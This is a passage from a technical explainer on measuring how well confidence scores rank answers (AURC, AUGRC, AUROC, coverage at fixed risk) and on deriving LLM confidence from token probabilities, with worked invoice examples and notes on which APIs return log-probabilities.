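AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the top k ÷ k), for k from 1 to n

The last column adds up to 2.219, and dividing by the ten answers gives an AURC of 0.222. Lower is better. Some papers plot accuracy instead of risk and report one minus the AURC, which is 0.778 here.

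This AURC is hard to interpret without reference points. If the four wrong answers had the four lowest scores, the AURC would be 0.113, the best possible for a system with four errors in ten. If they had the four highest scores, it would be 0.738. A random order gives 0.4 on average, because any group of answers picked at random has an expected error rate of 40%. The actual AURC is a little closer to the best value than to the random average.

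### Why errors near the top cost most

A wrong answer at rank r raises the error count for every k from r to n, so its contribution to the AURC is:

(1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n)

The error at rank 3 adds 0.143 to the area, and the errors at ranks 7, 9 and 10 add 0.048, 0.021 and 0.010. The confident mistake at rank 3 accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and it would have added 0.293 at rank 1.

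The error at rank 3 adds 14 times as much to the AURC as the error at rank 10, for two reasons. First, it counts at eight of the ten coverages, while the error at rank 10 counts at only one. This alone would make its contribution eight times as large. Second, selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers, which is small near the top of the ranking. Critics of the AURC object to this second effect.

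Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, work out the same weighting for an unlimited supply of answers. The AURC is then the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by a weight:

weight = −ln(1 − G)

Here G is the share of all answers that score no higher than the wrong one. The weights average 1 over all answers, so the AURC is the error rate with each error weighted by its rank. An error in the middle of the order has a weight of 0.69, and one that scores higher than 99% of answers has a weight of 4.6. An error counts for more than it does in the ordinary error rate if its score is in roughly the top 37%.

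### The lowest possible AURC

Even with a perfect order, the AURC can't reach zero unless every answer is correct, because at full coverage the firm accepts all the errors. Suppose a system has an error rate of e and all its wrong answers score below all its correct ones. The firm accepts no errors until coverage reaches 1 − e. At a higher coverage c, the accepted answers include all the correct ones, so the selective risk is 1 − (1 − e)/c. The area under that part of the curve is:

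∫ (1 − (1 − e)/c) dc, from 1 − e to 1, = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

This formula, which Geifman and colleagues derived, gives the lowest possible area under the curve for a system with error rate e. It replaces a sum with an integral, so it is slightly off for small test sets. For the ten answers, it gives 0.094, while the exact sum is 0.113. For the 10,000 images, it gives 0.04800, while the exact sum is 0.04802.

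The floor is close to e²/2 when the error rate e is low. It is 0.001 when 5% of answers are wrong, 0.005 at 10% and 0.021 at 20%. A random order gives an area of e, because the expected error rate is then the same at every coverage. Accuracy therefore determines both ends of the range for a system with useful scores.

As a result, AURC alone can't show which of two models has better confidence scores if their accuracy differs. The table compares three hypothetical systems, each with a very large number of answers.

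| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Order of the scores | random | perfect | random |
| AURC | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.400 |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | 0.306 |
| Normalized AURC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.080 | 0.200 |

System A has a lower AURC than B although its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check, so a lower AURC does not prove that a system has better confidence scores. A firm might still prefer A because it could accept all of A's answers with 5% errors, whereas B can process at most 60% of the documents without errors and leaves much of the rest for people. AURC is a reasonable basis for choosing between whole systems. Traub and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jäger and colleagues in support of judging accuracy and ranking together, since the choice of confidence method often also affects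 the classifier.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tests three language models under five policies for declining to answer. It reports AURC as a measure of "confidence ranking quality", with ECE as a supplementary check. That description of AURC is accurate only when the systems being compared make the same number of errors. The same caution applies to the DUDE leaderboard, where models differ widely in accuracy.

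### Excess AURC and AUROC

Geifman and colleagues saw that AURC values from different problems weren't comparable, so they subtracted the lowest AURC that any ordering of the same answers could reach. The result, the excess AURC, is zero when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. For the ten answers it is 0.222 − 0.113 = 0.109.

Subtraction fixes only the lower end of the range. A random order has an excess AURC of −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which still depends on the error rate. Systems A and C both have random scores, but their excess AURCs are 0.049 and 0.306. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides the excess by the value for a random order:

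normalized AURC = (AURC − floor) ÷ (error rate − floor)

This gives perfect confidence scores a value of 0 and random ones a value of 1, whatever the accuracy. The ten answers get 0.38. Errors near the top of the confidence ranking are still weighted as heavily as before.

AUROC doesn't measure accuracy, because it compares only pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The ten answers contain 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. Every misordered pair counts the same, wherever it occurs in the ranking. This makes AUROC the most direct measure of ranking, but it can't show whether a system is worth using, since a model that gets 90% of its answers wrong can have an AUROC of 1.

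### The generalized area, AUGRC

Traub and colleagues argue that the fault in AURC comes from averaging selective risk over thresholds. Selective risk is the chance that an answer is wrong given that the firm has accepted it. This is the right figure for someone who holds an accepted answer and wants to know how far to trust it. For judging a system before any threshold exists, they propose the generalized risk, the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong:

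generalized risk = wrong accepted answers ÷ all answers

If a firm receives 10,000 invoices a day, accepts 20% of the totals and gets 5% of those wrong, it pays 100 wrong amounts a day. Selective risk is 5% and generalized risk is 1%. Generalized risk makes the financial cost easier to estimate, because multiplying it by the number of invoices gives the number of wrong payments. But it is also low whenever the firm accepts few answers, so it means little unless coverage is known.

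The area under the generalized curve, AUGRC, averages this risk over all coverages. A wrong answer at rank r of n adds (n − r + 1)/n², so the errors at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10 of the ten answers add 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.15. The error at rank 3 adds eight times as much as the one at rank 10, compared with 14 times as much in the area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve.

For large test sets, AUGRC follows from accuracy and AUROC alone:

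AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

The second term is the floor for a perfect order and the first is the cost of misordered pairs. For the ten answers, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, slightly below the exact average because the test set is so small. AUGRC can also be read as half the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and has the higher score. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half in their description, but their formula requires it.)

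AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. AURC does not guarantee this. But like AURC, AUGRC combines accuracy with ranking and puts system A ahead of system B. An evaluator still needs AUROC or a normalized measure to compare confidence scores across models of different accuracy.

### When the measures disagree

*Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage at a fixed risk as the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within a chosen limit. This is the most direct measure of how many questions a model can answer at an error rate the user accepts, which neither accuracy nor the area under a risk-coverage curve shows. In the paper's example, a model that answers questions about videos with sound was right on over 77% of questions overall, but it could answer only about 14% of them if its error rate had to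 stay at 1%.

The next table keeps the same ten answers, four of them wrong, and changes only their order. Excess AURC is AURC minus 0.113, so it ranks the four rows in the same order as AURC.

| Ranks of the wrong answers | AURC | AUROC | AUGRC | Coverage at 10% risk | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 9, 10 (original) | 0.222 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 20% | 60% |
| 1, 8, 9, 10 | 0.358 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0% | 70% |
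| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.307 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 30% | 30% |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 (perfect) | 0.113 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 60% | 70% |

The second and third rows show the conflict. A correct answer outscores a wrong one in three quarters of the pairs in the second row, but in only half of them in the third, which is no better than chance. AUROC and AUGRC both rate the second row much better. The third row still has the lower AURC, because the second has one error at the very top of its ranking, which AURC weights heavily.

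Which is right depends on how many errors the firm can accept. With a limit of 10%, the second order is useless, because every threshold that accepts any answers also accepts the confident mistake, and none accepts enough correct answers to bring the error rate down to 10%. With a limit of 20%, the second order allows as much coverage as a perfect order, and the third allows less than half of that. A firm that knows its limit should compare coverage at that limit and give less weight to the areas under the curves.

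AURC can also differ between rankings that have the same AUROC and accuracy. If the wrong answers are at ranks 2, 8, 9 and 10, or at 5, 7, 8 and 9, the AUROC is still 0.79 and the AUGRC 0.15, as in the original order, but the AURC is 0.258 in the first case and 0.187 in the second.

These conflicts also occur on real data. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three on five of the six. On one set of 10,000 images, a method with higher accuracy and a better AUROC than another had a worse AURC, mostly because four of its 446 errors had very high confidence scores. The most confident errors were images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

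That last detail matters for document questions, where string comparison marks some correct answers as wrong. Suppose a system gets 5% of its answers wrong and gives all of them lower confidence than its correct answers, for an AURC of 0.0013. If the scorer also marks a random 1% of the correct answers as wrong, the measured AURC rises to about 0.011, nearly nine times as high. The AUGRC rises from 0.0013 to 0.0062, about five times as high. AUGRC is therefore less sensitive to scoring mistakes than AURC, but they still raise it substantially.

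### Tied scores

The formula for AURC assumes that every answer has a different score, but ties are common in practice. Setiawan's models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and two of the policies assign zero to every question they decline. A system that used only whole numbers on that scale would have 101 possible scores for DUDE's 11,448 test questions.

A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so the firm has to accept all of them or none. Zhou and colleagues' formula for AURC also keeps tied answers together. Software that sorts the answers and works down the list will instead break ties by their order in the file.

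Suppose the system labels the first five of the ten answers "high" and the other five "low". The first group has one error and the second has three. If the software accepts each group as a whole, the selective risk is 0.2 for the first five answers and 0.4, the error rate over all ten, for the rest, so the AURC is 0.300. If it breaks ties at random, the AURC averages 0.271. If it lists the correct answers first within each group, the AURC is 0.149, and if it lists the wrong ones first, 0.439. Because the same scores can produce all four figures, a published AURC for a method with few distinct scores is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it handled ties.

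AUROC counts a tied pair as half right, so a constant score gets an AUROC of 0.5. Accepting all tied answers together gives it an AURC equal to the error rate. Both values are what a random score would get on average.

### Estimates from small samples

The left end of the curve is computed from very few answers. The selective risk of the most confident answer is either 0 or 1, and it counts as much in the average as the selective risk of the whole test set. Zhou and colleagues show that weights estimated from a finite sample are biased, generally too high for low-ranked answers and too low for high-ranked ones. The bias shrinks as the sample grows.

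They prove that the error of the estimate falls at a rate of √(ln n / n). At that rate, going from 500 answers to 2,000 would cut the error by about 45%, slightly less than the usual 50% for four times as much data. In experiments on images and product reviews, they split test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 items and compared each batch with the full set. The average error fell steadily as the batches grew.

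If the scores are random, the verdicts are independent and the error rate is e, the AURC on n questions has a standard deviation of roughly √(2e(1 − e)/n), which is 1.4 times that of the error rate itself. At an error rate of 40%, it is 0.0065 on DUDE's test set and 0.031 on a set of 500 questions. Useful scores would change these figures somewhat. A gap of 0.02 between two methods tested on separate sets of 500 questions could easily be chance. If both methods score the same answers, they share much of the noise, so the comparison is more reliable.

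Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, a simpler formula that Franc and colleagues had proposed in 2023 as a lower bound on AURC. SELE replaces the logarithmic weight with the answer's rank, counted from the bottom and divided by n. Its values were far too low, and doubling them tended to make them too high, so Zhou and colleagues reject it as an estimate of AURC. For answers that are simply right or wrong, however, SELE is the same formula as AUGRC, which the other paper recommends as a better measure. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they have different aims, but an AUGRC value can't be used in place of an AURC value.

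When an evaluator searches the test set for the largest coverage that meets a fixed risk limit, the search tends to find a point where errors happened to be few. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require an upper confidence bound on the selective risk, not just the observed rate, to meet the limit. On a standard set of small images, with a limit of 1%, their threshold accepted 78.6% of a separate test set, and 0.92% of the accepted answers were wrong. The bound holds with 99.9% probability if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

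### Changing the scores without changing the order

AURC, AUROC, AUGRC and coverage at a fixed risk depend only on how the confidence scores rank the answers and on which answers are wrong, so changing the scores without changing their order does not affect these measures. Such a change can substantially alter ECE, because ECE compares the scores themselves with accuracy.

Halving all ten scores lowers the top score from 0.95 to 0.475 and the lowest from 0.30 to 0.15, but the AURC stays at 0.222 because the order of the scores doesn't change. The ECE rises from 0.218 to 0.324 with five bins of two answers, and from 0.092 to 0.254 with two bins of five.

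The AURC can also change while the ECE stays the same. If the answer at rank 3 had been correct and the one at rank 4 wrong, each of the five bins would hold the same scores and the same number of errors, so the ECE would stay at 0.218, but the AURC would fall to 0.189.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) combines the confidence scores of two language models that debate a question. The combined scores are overconfident because the two models partly repeat the same evidence. Multiplying the combined log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one positive number reduces the overconfidence. This improves ECE and the Brier score but leaves the area under the accuracy curve unchanged, because the area depends only on the order of the answers, which the multiplication preserves.

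Training can improve a model's ECE while making its confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a loss that ECE alone would not show. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on four sets of questions. One of the methods they compared, RLCR, trains a model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right. After this training, a Llama model's average ECE improved slightly, from 0.173 to 0.163, but its AUROC fell from 0.747 to 0.702. The other two models followed the same pattern. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the untrained models' confidence came from the agreement among repeated answers and the trained models' from a number they stated.

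The invariance has two conditions. First, the change must keep different scores different. A recalibration that maps every score between 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.85 creates ties, which can change the AURC.

Tran and colleagues write that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of answers by confidence and so has no effect on which answers a system should decline. This is true when the temperature adjusts the final confidence score, as in Elahi and colleagues' work. It can be false when the temperature adjusts the probabilities of all the candidate answers and the system then takes the highest one as its confidence. Suppose the candidates for one question have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those for another have 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first question has the higher confidence. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales each set to add up to 1. The highest values become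 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

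## Why confidence is read from token probabilities

Calibration error and risk-coverage curves can be computed for any confidence score. In systems that generate their answers, the score usually comes from token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. These measure how likely the model was to write an answer, which can be very different from how likely the answer is to be correct.

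### From single tokens to a whole answer

At each step, a generating model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may take the most probable token or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. Each probability therefore depends on the document, the question and the tokens already written. The chain rule of probability says that multiplying them gives the probability of the whole string:

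P(answer | document, question) = Π P(token i | document, question, tokens before i)

Suppose a model writes "$4,318.50" as the six tokens "$", "4", ",", "318", "." and "50", with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.96. The product is 0.80, so if we sampled a thousand answers from this model, about 800 would begin with these six tokens. Software usually stores the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, and adds them. The logprob of "318" is ln 0.90, or −0.105.

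Token probabilities are convenient because the model already computes them to write the answer. They need no second call and no labelled data. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, call the extra computation negligible. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, say token probabilities are natural candidates for confidence scores because they already lie between 0 and 1. But that is true of every probability, so it doesn't show that these ones measure correctness. The 0.80 is the chance that the model writes this string, while a reviewer needs to know how likely the string is to be right.

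Models that copy their answers from the document commonly score an answer by multiplying the probability of the chosen start position by that of the chosen end position. The score uses two probabilities however long the answer is, so it doesn't automatically shrink with length. But the probabilities are assigned to positions in the text, so an answer that appears more than once can get a low score. If the invoice total appears on pages 1 and 3 and the model splits its start and end probabilities evenly between them, each copy scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the model gives no other amount any probability.

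### A correct answer can have several wordings

A generative model can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model reads a contract and, for the hourly wage, gives a probability of 0.45 to "$5", 0.30 to "$5 per hour", 0.20 to "5 dollars" and 0.05 to "$7". The right amount has a total probability of 0.95, but the model returns "$5" with a score of 0.45. For the deposit, it gives 0.55 to "$120" and 0.45 to "$170". The deposit answer gets the higher score, although its amount has a probability of only 0.55, compared with 0.95 for the wage. Monotonic recalibration can't fix this because it keeps the scores in the same order.

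One remedy is to combine the probabilities of wordings that mean the same. Lamb and colleagues draw ten answers to the same question, use a second model to group those with the same meaning, and add up the probabilities in each group after adjusting for length. When the question is whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is, the probabilities of "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" then count toward the same answer. This gives up the main attraction of token probabilities, which was that a single answer provided them with no extra computation. For invoices, a remedy that takes less computation is to tell the model to copy the amount exactly as printed, which should leave it fewer wordings to choose from.

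Probability also splits when a question has several different correct answers, such as "Name one of the companies that signed this contract." In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, because there were more ways to be right. Its average confidence, computed from the probability of the generated text, fell from 77.6% to 71.0%.

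The model had been overconfident, so the fall in confidence narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 30 points to 9. But it does harm when both kinds of question are in the same queue, because the easier questions then get the lower scores. Wang and colleagues found that AUROC fell for most of the 15 methods they tested as the mix became more varied. Confidence also fell more steeply for large models than for small ones, perhaps because large models can produce more of the correct answers and alternate among them.

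### A wrong start can make the rest look certain

Suppose an invoice has a subtotal of $3,925.91 and a total of $4,318.50, and the question asks for the total. After writing "$", the model gives "3" a probability of 0.55 and "4" a probability of 0.45, and it writes "3". The only sensible continuation is then the rest of the subtotal, so ",", "925", "." and "91" each get 0.99. These later probabilities are conditional on the amount starting with 3, so their high values are justified.

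All the doubt about which amount to report is in a single token. If "$" also had a probability of 0.99, the product of the six token probabilities would be 0.52 and their average 0.92, so whether a reviewer sees the warning depends on the aggregation rule. If the two amounts had started with the same digits, the doubt would have been in a later token.

Some errors contain no low-probability token. If a smudged 1 looks exactly like a 7, a model can give the 7 a probability of 0.99 and be wrong. Token probabilities show uncertainty only where the model gave substantial probability to more than one token.

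### Training targets the text

A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust raw token probabilities, since this training doesn't teach the model to estimate whether a finished answer is correct.

Token probabilities are predictions of text, but they can also indicate whether an answer is correct. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. As Lamb and colleagues note, this is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. A model could therefore be well calibrated about text, meaning that 80% of the continuations it gives a probability of 0.8 do come next. This calibration would carry over to correctness if the text to be predicted were always a correct answer in the expected wording.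 Training on labelled document questions comes close to this, because the text to be predicted is the reference answer, while training on web pages is much further from it. Lamb and colleagues also report that later training on human feedback often makes calibration worse, so a chat model's probabilities may not be reliable even as predictions of text.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may already state the answer, as in "so the total due is $4,318.50", and the answer tokens then only repeat it. When this happens, their probabilities are so close to 1 that they barely differ from one answer to the next.

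Ma and colleagues measured this on five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. On the hardest set, Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 81.0% of the answers right. When they averaged the probabilities of the final answer tokens, the expected calibration error was 0.190, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was also 0.190. Since 0.810 and 0.190 add up to 1, the average confidence must have been almost exactly 1, for the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Accuracy and calibration error also add up to 1 for this model on the other two sets, and to about 0.99 for Llama-3.1-8B on an easier set, where it got 82.4% of the answers right.

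These figures measure only calibration, and scores as close as 0.9999 and 0.99999 could still rank answers usefully. Ma and colleagues found that scores from the whole output, including the reasoning, had lower calibration errors than scores from the answer alone. This is consistent with their finding that the average token probability tended to rise during solutions that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one.

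A system that returns only an amount, with no reasoning before it, avoids this problem. Ma and colleagues' questions also involved no documents. Reasoning about a scanned page may not leave the same traces as reasoning about arithmetic, because a model could misread a digit at the start and then reason flawlessly from it.

### Which tokens to count

In a short answer with no reasoning, most of the output may be irrelevant to the score. Instead of "The total amount due is $4,318.50", the model could just as well have begun with "The amount payable is". Uncertainty about which opening to use lowers the probability of the whole string but is unrelated to the amount. Lamb and colleagues call such words filler tokens, and found that a recalibration method with a separate temperature for each token overfitted to them.

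Using only the answer's token probabilities requires software that can find the answer in the output. Ma and colleagues search for a fixed marker before the final answer and warn that output in an unexpected format can cause extraction errors. The answer can also start in the middle of a token, for example when a tokenizer joins a quotation mark to the dollar sign after it.

The product of the token probabilities must include the token that ends the output. Otherwise, it is the probability that the output *begins* with the answer. Suppose a model writes "New Delhi" and is unsure whether to stop or add ", India". That doubt lowers only the end token's probability. Stopping early is harmless for place names, but it is an error if the model drops the cents after "$4,318" or reports only one of two penalties in a contract. If the software never receives the end token's probability, the score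 can't reflect this doubt.

Punctuation inside a number carries much more information than a full stop at the end of a sentence. The decimal point distinguishes $4,318.50 from $431,850, so a confidence score that excludes all punctuation could miss the one doubtful token.

Business systems often ask for the answer as JSON, a structured text format, for example {"total_due": "$4,318.50"}. The braces and the field name are the same for every invoice, so their probabilities are close to 1 and raise the average whether or not the answer is correct. The wrong subtotal above had an average of 0.92 over six tokens. Adding eight JSON tokens with a probability of 1 raises that average to 0.96.

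Some of the syntax should be kept, however. The closing quotation mark acts as an end token, so its probability shows how likely the model was to end the value there. If the format allows "null" for a missing value, an opening quotation mark means that the model has given an answer instead of "null". For DUDE's unanswerable questions, that could be the most informative token in the output. Some software forces the output into a fixed format by blocking all tokens that would break it. If it then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, a token that is the only one allowed gets a probability of 1, however unlikely it was before the rescaling.

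The way a tokenizer splits numbers affects the score too. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the middle digit of "318" and 1 to the other two. A tokenizer that keeps "318" whole gives one token with a probability of 0.7, while one that splits it into digits gives three tokens with probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 1. The product is 0.7 in both cases, but the average is 0.7 in the first and 0.9 in the second. A review threshold set on averages for one model may therefore be wrong for a model with a different tokenizer, even if both assign the same probabilities to the digits on the same invoice.

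### Other signals of confidence

The alternative that takes the least computation is to prompt the model to state its confidence along with its answer, which adds a few tokens and works with any interface. The stated numbers tend to be high and close together. Hobelsberger and colleagues prompted a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to rate its answers from 0 to 100. On grade-school mathematics problems, its average stated confidence was 98.8, but only 65.1% of its answers were correct. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.548. Wang and colleagues tested a much larger Llama model. On questions with one correct answer, its average stated confidence was 94.8, and it got 48.0% of them right.

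Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The score, called p(True), is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This avoids the problem of competing wordings, because the model judges one answer instead of choosing among several ways to write it. It requires a second pass over the question and answer, and presumably over the pages too for document questions. Ma and colleagues added the true-or-false question to the end of the original output so that the model could reuse its earlier computation, which cut token processing by 88% on average with similar calibration.

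The weakness of p(True) is that the same model answers the question and checks the answer. On the hardest mathematics set, p(True) roughly halved the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.622 with confidence read from its answer tokens to 0.333. For a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, the error hardly changed, from 0.637 to 0.634. That model got only 32.0% of the answers right, so with an error this large it must have rated nearly all its answers as true.

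A system can also ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Comparing the answers by meaning allows for different wordings, and the method needs no access to token probabilities. Five samples take about five times as much computation as one, or less if the system can reuse its processing of the document. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets the highest possible agreement score, which is a serious weakness when the cause is a smudged digit on the page. When a question has several correct answers, agreement can be low even if every answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' test of the 70-billion-parameter model, the agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9% as the number of correct answers rose from one to six, more than twice the fall in the score from token probabilities.

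Ma and colleagues tried a variant that keeps the answer fixed, randomly switches off parts of the network, and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change. This reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B-Thinking on the hardest set of questions from 0.190 to 0.028. But the method took about five passes, and they had to tune the share of the network to switch off for each model and set of questions. It also requires control over the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial services.

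The closest test to document question answering is Hobelsberger and colleagues' on SQuAD 2.0, where the answers are short pieces of a given passage. They removed the questions that had no answer.

| Signal | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 638 | 86.8% | 0.124 | 0.573 |
| Agreement among five answers | 310 | 83.2% | 0.149 | 0.758 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 310 | 89.0% | 0.122 | 0.836 |
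| Probability combined with agreement | 310 | 89.0% | 0.062 | 0.844 |

The probability of the answer ranked answers much better than stated confidence and somewhat better than agreement, with a fraction of the computation that agreement requires. But an accuracy of 89.0% on 310 questions leaves only about 34 wrong answers, too few to distinguish 0.836 from 0.844. The calibration errors are harder to interpret because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the logarithm of the probability so that scores on the test answers ranged from 0 to 1. The same answer would have scored differently in a different set of questions. They also tested only one small model, on clean text passages, which are easier to read than scanned invoices.

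### Which interfaces return token probabilities

A firm that runs an open model on its own computers can read every token probability. Hobelsberger and colleagues chose a Llama model partly for this reason. Commercial providers decide what their services return, and by October 2026 several had withdrawn or restricted token probabilities for their newest models.

According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, developers can still request log-probabilities with the output text, and the response then lists each token with its bytes, log-probability and most likely alternatives. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove the request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, do not, so neither can supply token probabilities for a confidence score.

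JSON output may be a further obstacle. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the list of log-probabilities came back empty whenever the request specified a JSON format, even with reasoning switched off. The report covers one user's tests on older models, but invoice systems depend on getting JSON output and log-probabilities together, so the combination is worth testing before building on it.

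Google stopped returning log-probabilities from its newer Gemini models within about a year of announcing them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. In 2026, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was intended and that no 3.X model returns them any more. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, but it is supported by an error message from the service, which a developer quotes in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*: "Logprobs is not supported for this model."

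Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format through a compatibility layer intended mainly for testing. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists both log-probability settings as ignored. Most unsupported settings cause no error message, so a developer may not notice that the log probabilities are missing. The page does not cover Anthropic's own Claude interface. The layer also returns only one answer per request, so measuring agreement among five answers takes five requests.

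When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can partly replace them. Wang and colleagues computed p(True) in two ways, from the probability of the token "True" and by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model said "True". For the 70-billion-parameter model on questions with one correct answer, the average scores were 79.2% and 79.3%. Counting gives only a few distinct scores unless the system asks many times, so a firm that wants fine distinctions between invoices has to make extra calls.

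## Minimum, mean, geometric mean and product of token scores

A system that has a probability for every token in an answer still needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one confidence score. Four rules are common. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are:

product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

minimum = the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

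For any one answer, the four scores always come in the same order:

product ≤ minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ arithmetic mean

The product of the token probabilities can't exceed the smallest one, because it is that probability multiplied by others that are at most 1. If the smallest of n probabilities is m, their product is at least mⁿ, so their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, is at least m.

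The last inequality follows from ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x. Let a be the arithmetic mean and set x = pᵢ/a for each token. Adding up the n inequalities gives:

Σ ln(pᵢ/a) ≤ Σ (pᵢ/a) − n = n − n = 0

The average of the logarithms ln pᵢ is therefore at most ln a, which means that the geometric mean is at most a.

All four rules give the same score when an answer has only one token, such as "Yes", unless the software also counts the token that ends the output. The minimum, mean and geometric mean are also equal when all the tokens have the same probability.

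Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBE*, describe a method that stops a model's reasoning early once a short trial answer looks confident enough. They place the minimum and both means in one family, the power means:

M_α = ((p₁^α + … + pₙ^α) ÷ n)^(1/α)

The power mean of the token probabilities equals the arithmetic mean when its exponent α is 1, approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity. Lowering α gives more weight to the least likely tokens. The product isn't a power mean because it isn't an average, and every extra token with a probability below 1 lowers it.

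### One rule under several names

The geometric mean is also the exponential of the average log-probability:

geometric mean = e^((ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text (see the documentation of scorio, a software library for scoring model outputs). Software usually computes it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiating the result, because multiplying hundreds of small numbers can produce a number too small for the computer to store.

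Papers often call the geometric mean a "mean" or "average" without saying which kind. *I-CALM* (2026) gives it the subscript "avg". Ma and colleagues call it "joint", since it is the joint probability of the tokens adjusted for length, and *Functional Entropy* (2026) calls it "length-normalized sequence probability". This confusion can affect comparisons between papers. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that its calibration errors were calculated with the geometric mean, whereas a related paper used the arithmetic mean.

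### Three answers in three different orders

The next table applies the rules to three hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 0.99, one at 0.55 | 0.523 | 0.55 | 0.898 | 0.917 |
| B | six at 0.85 | 0.377 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C | one at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

From most to least confident, the answers rank A, B, C under both means; B, C, A under the minimum; and C, A, B under the product. A reviewer with time to check only the least confident answer would check C under either mean, A under the minimum and B under the product.

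If exactly one of the three answers is wrong, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends only on where the rule ranks that answer.

| Wrong answer | AURC, either mean | AURC, minimum | AURC, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.611 | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| B | 0.278 | 0.611 | 0.111 |
| C | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.611 |

Each rule is best in one case and worst in another. Which one to use depends on how the low token probabilities in an answer relate to its correctness, so arithmetic alone is not enough to choose a rule.

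### What each rule assumes

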